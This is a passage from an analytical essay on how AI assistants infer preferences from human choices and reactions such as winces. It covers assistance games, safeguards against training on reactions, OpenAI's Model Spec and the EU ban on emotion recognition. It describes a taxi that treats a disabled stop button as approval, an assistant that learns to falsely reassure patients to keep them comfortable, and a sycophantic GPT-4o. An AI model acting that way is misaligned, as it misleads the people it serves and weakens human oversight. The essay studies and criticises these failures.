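P(choice | reward function) ∝ exp(β × reward of what the choice leads to)

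The number β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If it is 0, they choose at random and the robot learns nothing.

For example, a passenger can press a stop button or leave it alone. Stopping is worth 0 to her. The taxi starts with equal probabilities that carrying on is worth −2 to her (perhaps because she has seen a cyclist) or +1. With β at 1, she presses the button with probability 0.88 if carrying on is bad and 0.27 if it is good. The likelihood ratio for a press is about 3.3, so a press raises the probability that carrying on is bad from 50 to 77 per cent.

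Under the formula, the taxi should also gain nothing by disabling the button, because she would then have only one option. That option has a probability of 1 whatever she wants, so her failure to press the button would not be evidence of her preferences. But this holds only if the taxi's calculation accounts for the disabled button. If it still includes pressing the button as an option, the taxi will treat her not pressing it as approval.

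Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer must add assumptions to the data, and the set of options and the value of β are two such assumptions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people can infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

A wince doesn't fit the formula easily, because nobody chooses to wince. The closest case Jeon and colleagues discuss is praise and punishment. Experiments have found that people reward or punish a robot based on how well it does compared with what they expected. A wince may similarly mean "worse than I hoped" rather than "you should have done something else".

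### Later work on the assumptions

Recent research has mostly tried to make these assumptions more realistic. One problem is that β may vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons that are likely to reflect a bias, just as an observer should give less weight to a wince when the room smells of drains. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out which actions suit them, whereas the usual formula assumes they already know exactly how good each option is.

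The set of options can also be a problem, because someone who demonstrates a task could have done it in countless other ways. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that the formula may then need an infinite set of choices. *MAVRL* (2026) combines several kinds of feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations and stops, but the feedback is simulated, so its results can't show whether real people behave as the formula predicts.

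Other researchers study assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help people build structures in Minecraft without telling it what they were building. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they had to take. The assistant's success depends on the player's real goal rather than the player's feedback, which removes the incentive to deceive the player. This is the best practical result so far for this approach, though a player's wish for a particular house is much simpler than most human values.

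An assistant in an assistance game needs a model of how people respond. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the assistant learns from a person's action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else. If she thanks the assistant for everything, her thanks tell it nothing about what she wants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change between rounds, unlike Everitt and Hutter's model. Tracking these changes is useful, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant should have caused them.

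### A wince at a truthful answer

Suppose a woman asks a medical assistant on her laptop what her blood test means. It truthfully answers that her result is in the diabetes range and that she should see a doctor for a second test. The laptop's camera records her wincing.

An assistant that maximises comfort will treat the wince as a failure. The next time someone has a result like hers, the assistant may tell them that such results are often nothing to worry about. That person will look relieved and may not see a doctor.

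A more careful assistant tries to do what she wants, but updates on the wince alone. It starts with a probability of 0.1 that she would rather not hear such frank answers. It thinks she would wince with probability 0.8 if so and 0.2 if not. After the wince, the probability is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If she winces again at the next sentence and the assistant treats this as independent evidence, the probability rises to 0.64, and the assistant will now give vaguer answers. It isn't trying to make her look calm, but she may end up as badly informed as she would have been by the assistant that was.

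A third assistant takes into account that bad news upsets even people who want to hear it. Suppose the news alone has a 0.7 probability of making anyone wince. The chance of a wince is then 0.94 if she dislikes frank answers and 0.76 if she doesn't, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 1.2. The probability that she would rather not know rises only from 0.1 to 0.12.

This assistant then asks whether she would like to go through what the result means now or leave it for the doctor. Suppose she would choose to go through it now with probability 0.9 if she wants frank answers and 0.2 if she would rather not know. If she chooses to go through it now, the probability that she would rather not know falls to about 0.03.

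| What the assistant does | Chance that she would rather not know | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises comfort | Not estimated | It reassures the next person |
| Updates on the wince alone | 31%, or 64% after a second wince | It becomes vague |
| Models other causes and asks | 12%, then 3% after her answer | It explains the result |

The question is worth asking even though the wince was weak evidence. She may have winced because her stomach hurts, which could matter medically, or because an uncle with diabetes lost a foot and she thinks the same will happen to her. The assistant might not have listed either cause. Brady thinks emotions are valuable because they hold a person's attention on something that may matter, and a wince can do the same for an assistant.

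She might also say she would rather hear the details from her doctor. The assistant should then leave them out, but it still has no reason to tell her the result is normal.

### Putting this into practice

Most existing systems do not keep explicit probabilities about what people value, so designers also need simpler safeguards. The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from studies of similar ones.

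One safeguard is to wait before asking people for a judgement. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, later ratings corrected a misleading first impression of the warm chatbots. But waiting helps only if people find out what went wrong, and many of the Claude users who had come to believe something false apparently had not. Waiting also won't reveal a change in someone's values if she has come to approve of it.

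A designer can also check reactions against what people endorse after some thought. Milli and colleagues found that re-sorting tweets by what readers said they wanted made the selection less angry but more one-sided. Jaques and colleagues used votes to check which signs of enjoyment went with approval, and designers could do the same with facial expressions. Suppose researchers ask users a day later whether they still think an answer was good, and find that 60 per cent of those who say yes had smiled, compared with 55 per cent of those who say no. The likelihood ratio of a smile is then only about 1.1, so the designer should stop relying on smiles. The designer should repeat the check as the system learns, because training can make the system more charming without making it benefit users more.

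Distress can serve as an alarm that makes the system stop and ask what is wrong. The closest test used an image generator that tried again when users' brain activity suggested dissatisfaction. Users were happier with the final images, though the extra attempts alone might explain that. The system also never asked users what was wrong. An alarm works only if the system gets no reward for silencing it. If the system is penalized whenever a user is distressed, for example, it will learn to avoid giving bad news.

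Designers can avoid this incentive by keeping reactions out of training and using them only to evaluate the finished system. Kirk and colleagues used people's sadness at parting this way and found an attachment that did not show up in the helpfulness ratings. But an evaluation is useful only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

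Reactions can also shape a system indirectly. A developer who builds a hundred versions of a chatbot and releases the one that gets the most smiles has selected for charm, even if no version was trained on smiles. This is a good reason to use such evaluations sparingly, mainly to reject versions that upset people for reasons they later endorse. On the present evidence, keeping reactions out of training looks like the safest of these measures, because it does not depend on interpreting them correctly.

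### Instructions as the clearest signal

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should serve what people value, within limits set by the company, and should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. Conversations, memories and other context also count as evidence of what people intend and prefer.

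This makes instructions evidence of something beyond the instructions themselves, as in the formal proposals. If the woman has told the assistant to be frank, a wince should not ordinarily override that instruction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model should not infer that they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

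The Spec also criticises both models that aim for immediate approval and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret sending it. But it should not treat its guess about what he will eventually think as "a decision the user has already made". Otherwise, a system that modelled people's reflective endorsement very well would have an excuse to overrule them.

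Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect it. Whether they eventually do will depend on the rewards used in training. The version of GPT-4o that flattered people had not been instructed to do so.

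### People who cannot easily explain themselves

Giving so much weight to instructions and considered judgements may favour articulate people. A lawyer can tell an assistant exactly what she wants and why, but a small child, a man with dementia or someone struggling in a second language may only be able to frown. Articulate people are also not always right about themselves. Huck Finn could give reasons for handing Jim over and none for protecting him, so an assistant that trusted his reasons over how sick he felt in the canoe would have helped send Jim back to slavery.

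Reflective endorsement requires information, calm and time, but not a good argument. People can show what they still stand by without explaining it, for example by pointing to a picture or making the same choice a week later. An assistant can ask simpler questions, or ask someone who knows the person well. It should also give reactions more weight when a person has no better way to communicate. If a man who can't speak pulls away whenever a carer runs a hot bath, that is important evidence, even though he can't explain what is wrong.

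This answers the objection for people who can reflect but struggle to put their thoughts into words, though not fully for infants or people with severe dementia, who may never be able to confirm or correct what an observer infers. Their reactions may be the best evidence available, but they are also least able to complain if a system learns to keep them quiet, so it is especially important not to reward the system for keeping them calm.

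### Where Europe forbids the measurement

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide* explains that the ban covers systems that read faces and voices. For example, an employer may not use a camera to find out whether staff are bored in meetings, but a system that detects distress for a genuine medical purpose could qualify for the exception.

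The preamble to the Act gives two main reasons. Lawmakers had serious doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary over time. They also worried that, given the imbalance of power at work and in schools, such intrusive systems could lead to unfair treatment. The evidence on faces supports the first reason, but better sensors might weaken it. The second would remain even if the sensors were perfect, since an employee can hardly tell her manager to stop watching her face. If her pay depended on looking cheerful, she would learn to look cheerful, and her smile would become worse evidence of how she felt.

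The ban is still in force in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July, added prohibited practices to the same article, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments also delayed other parts of the Act. Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* notes that emotion recognition outside the banned settings can count as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk assessment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that those duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

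*AI Omnibus deal*, a statement by the digital rights group EDRi, objects that the law still permits emotion recognition on migrants and other people on the move. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the ban, because a border guard has at least as much power over a frightened traveller as a manager has over an employee, and the traveller's fear is no easier to interpret.
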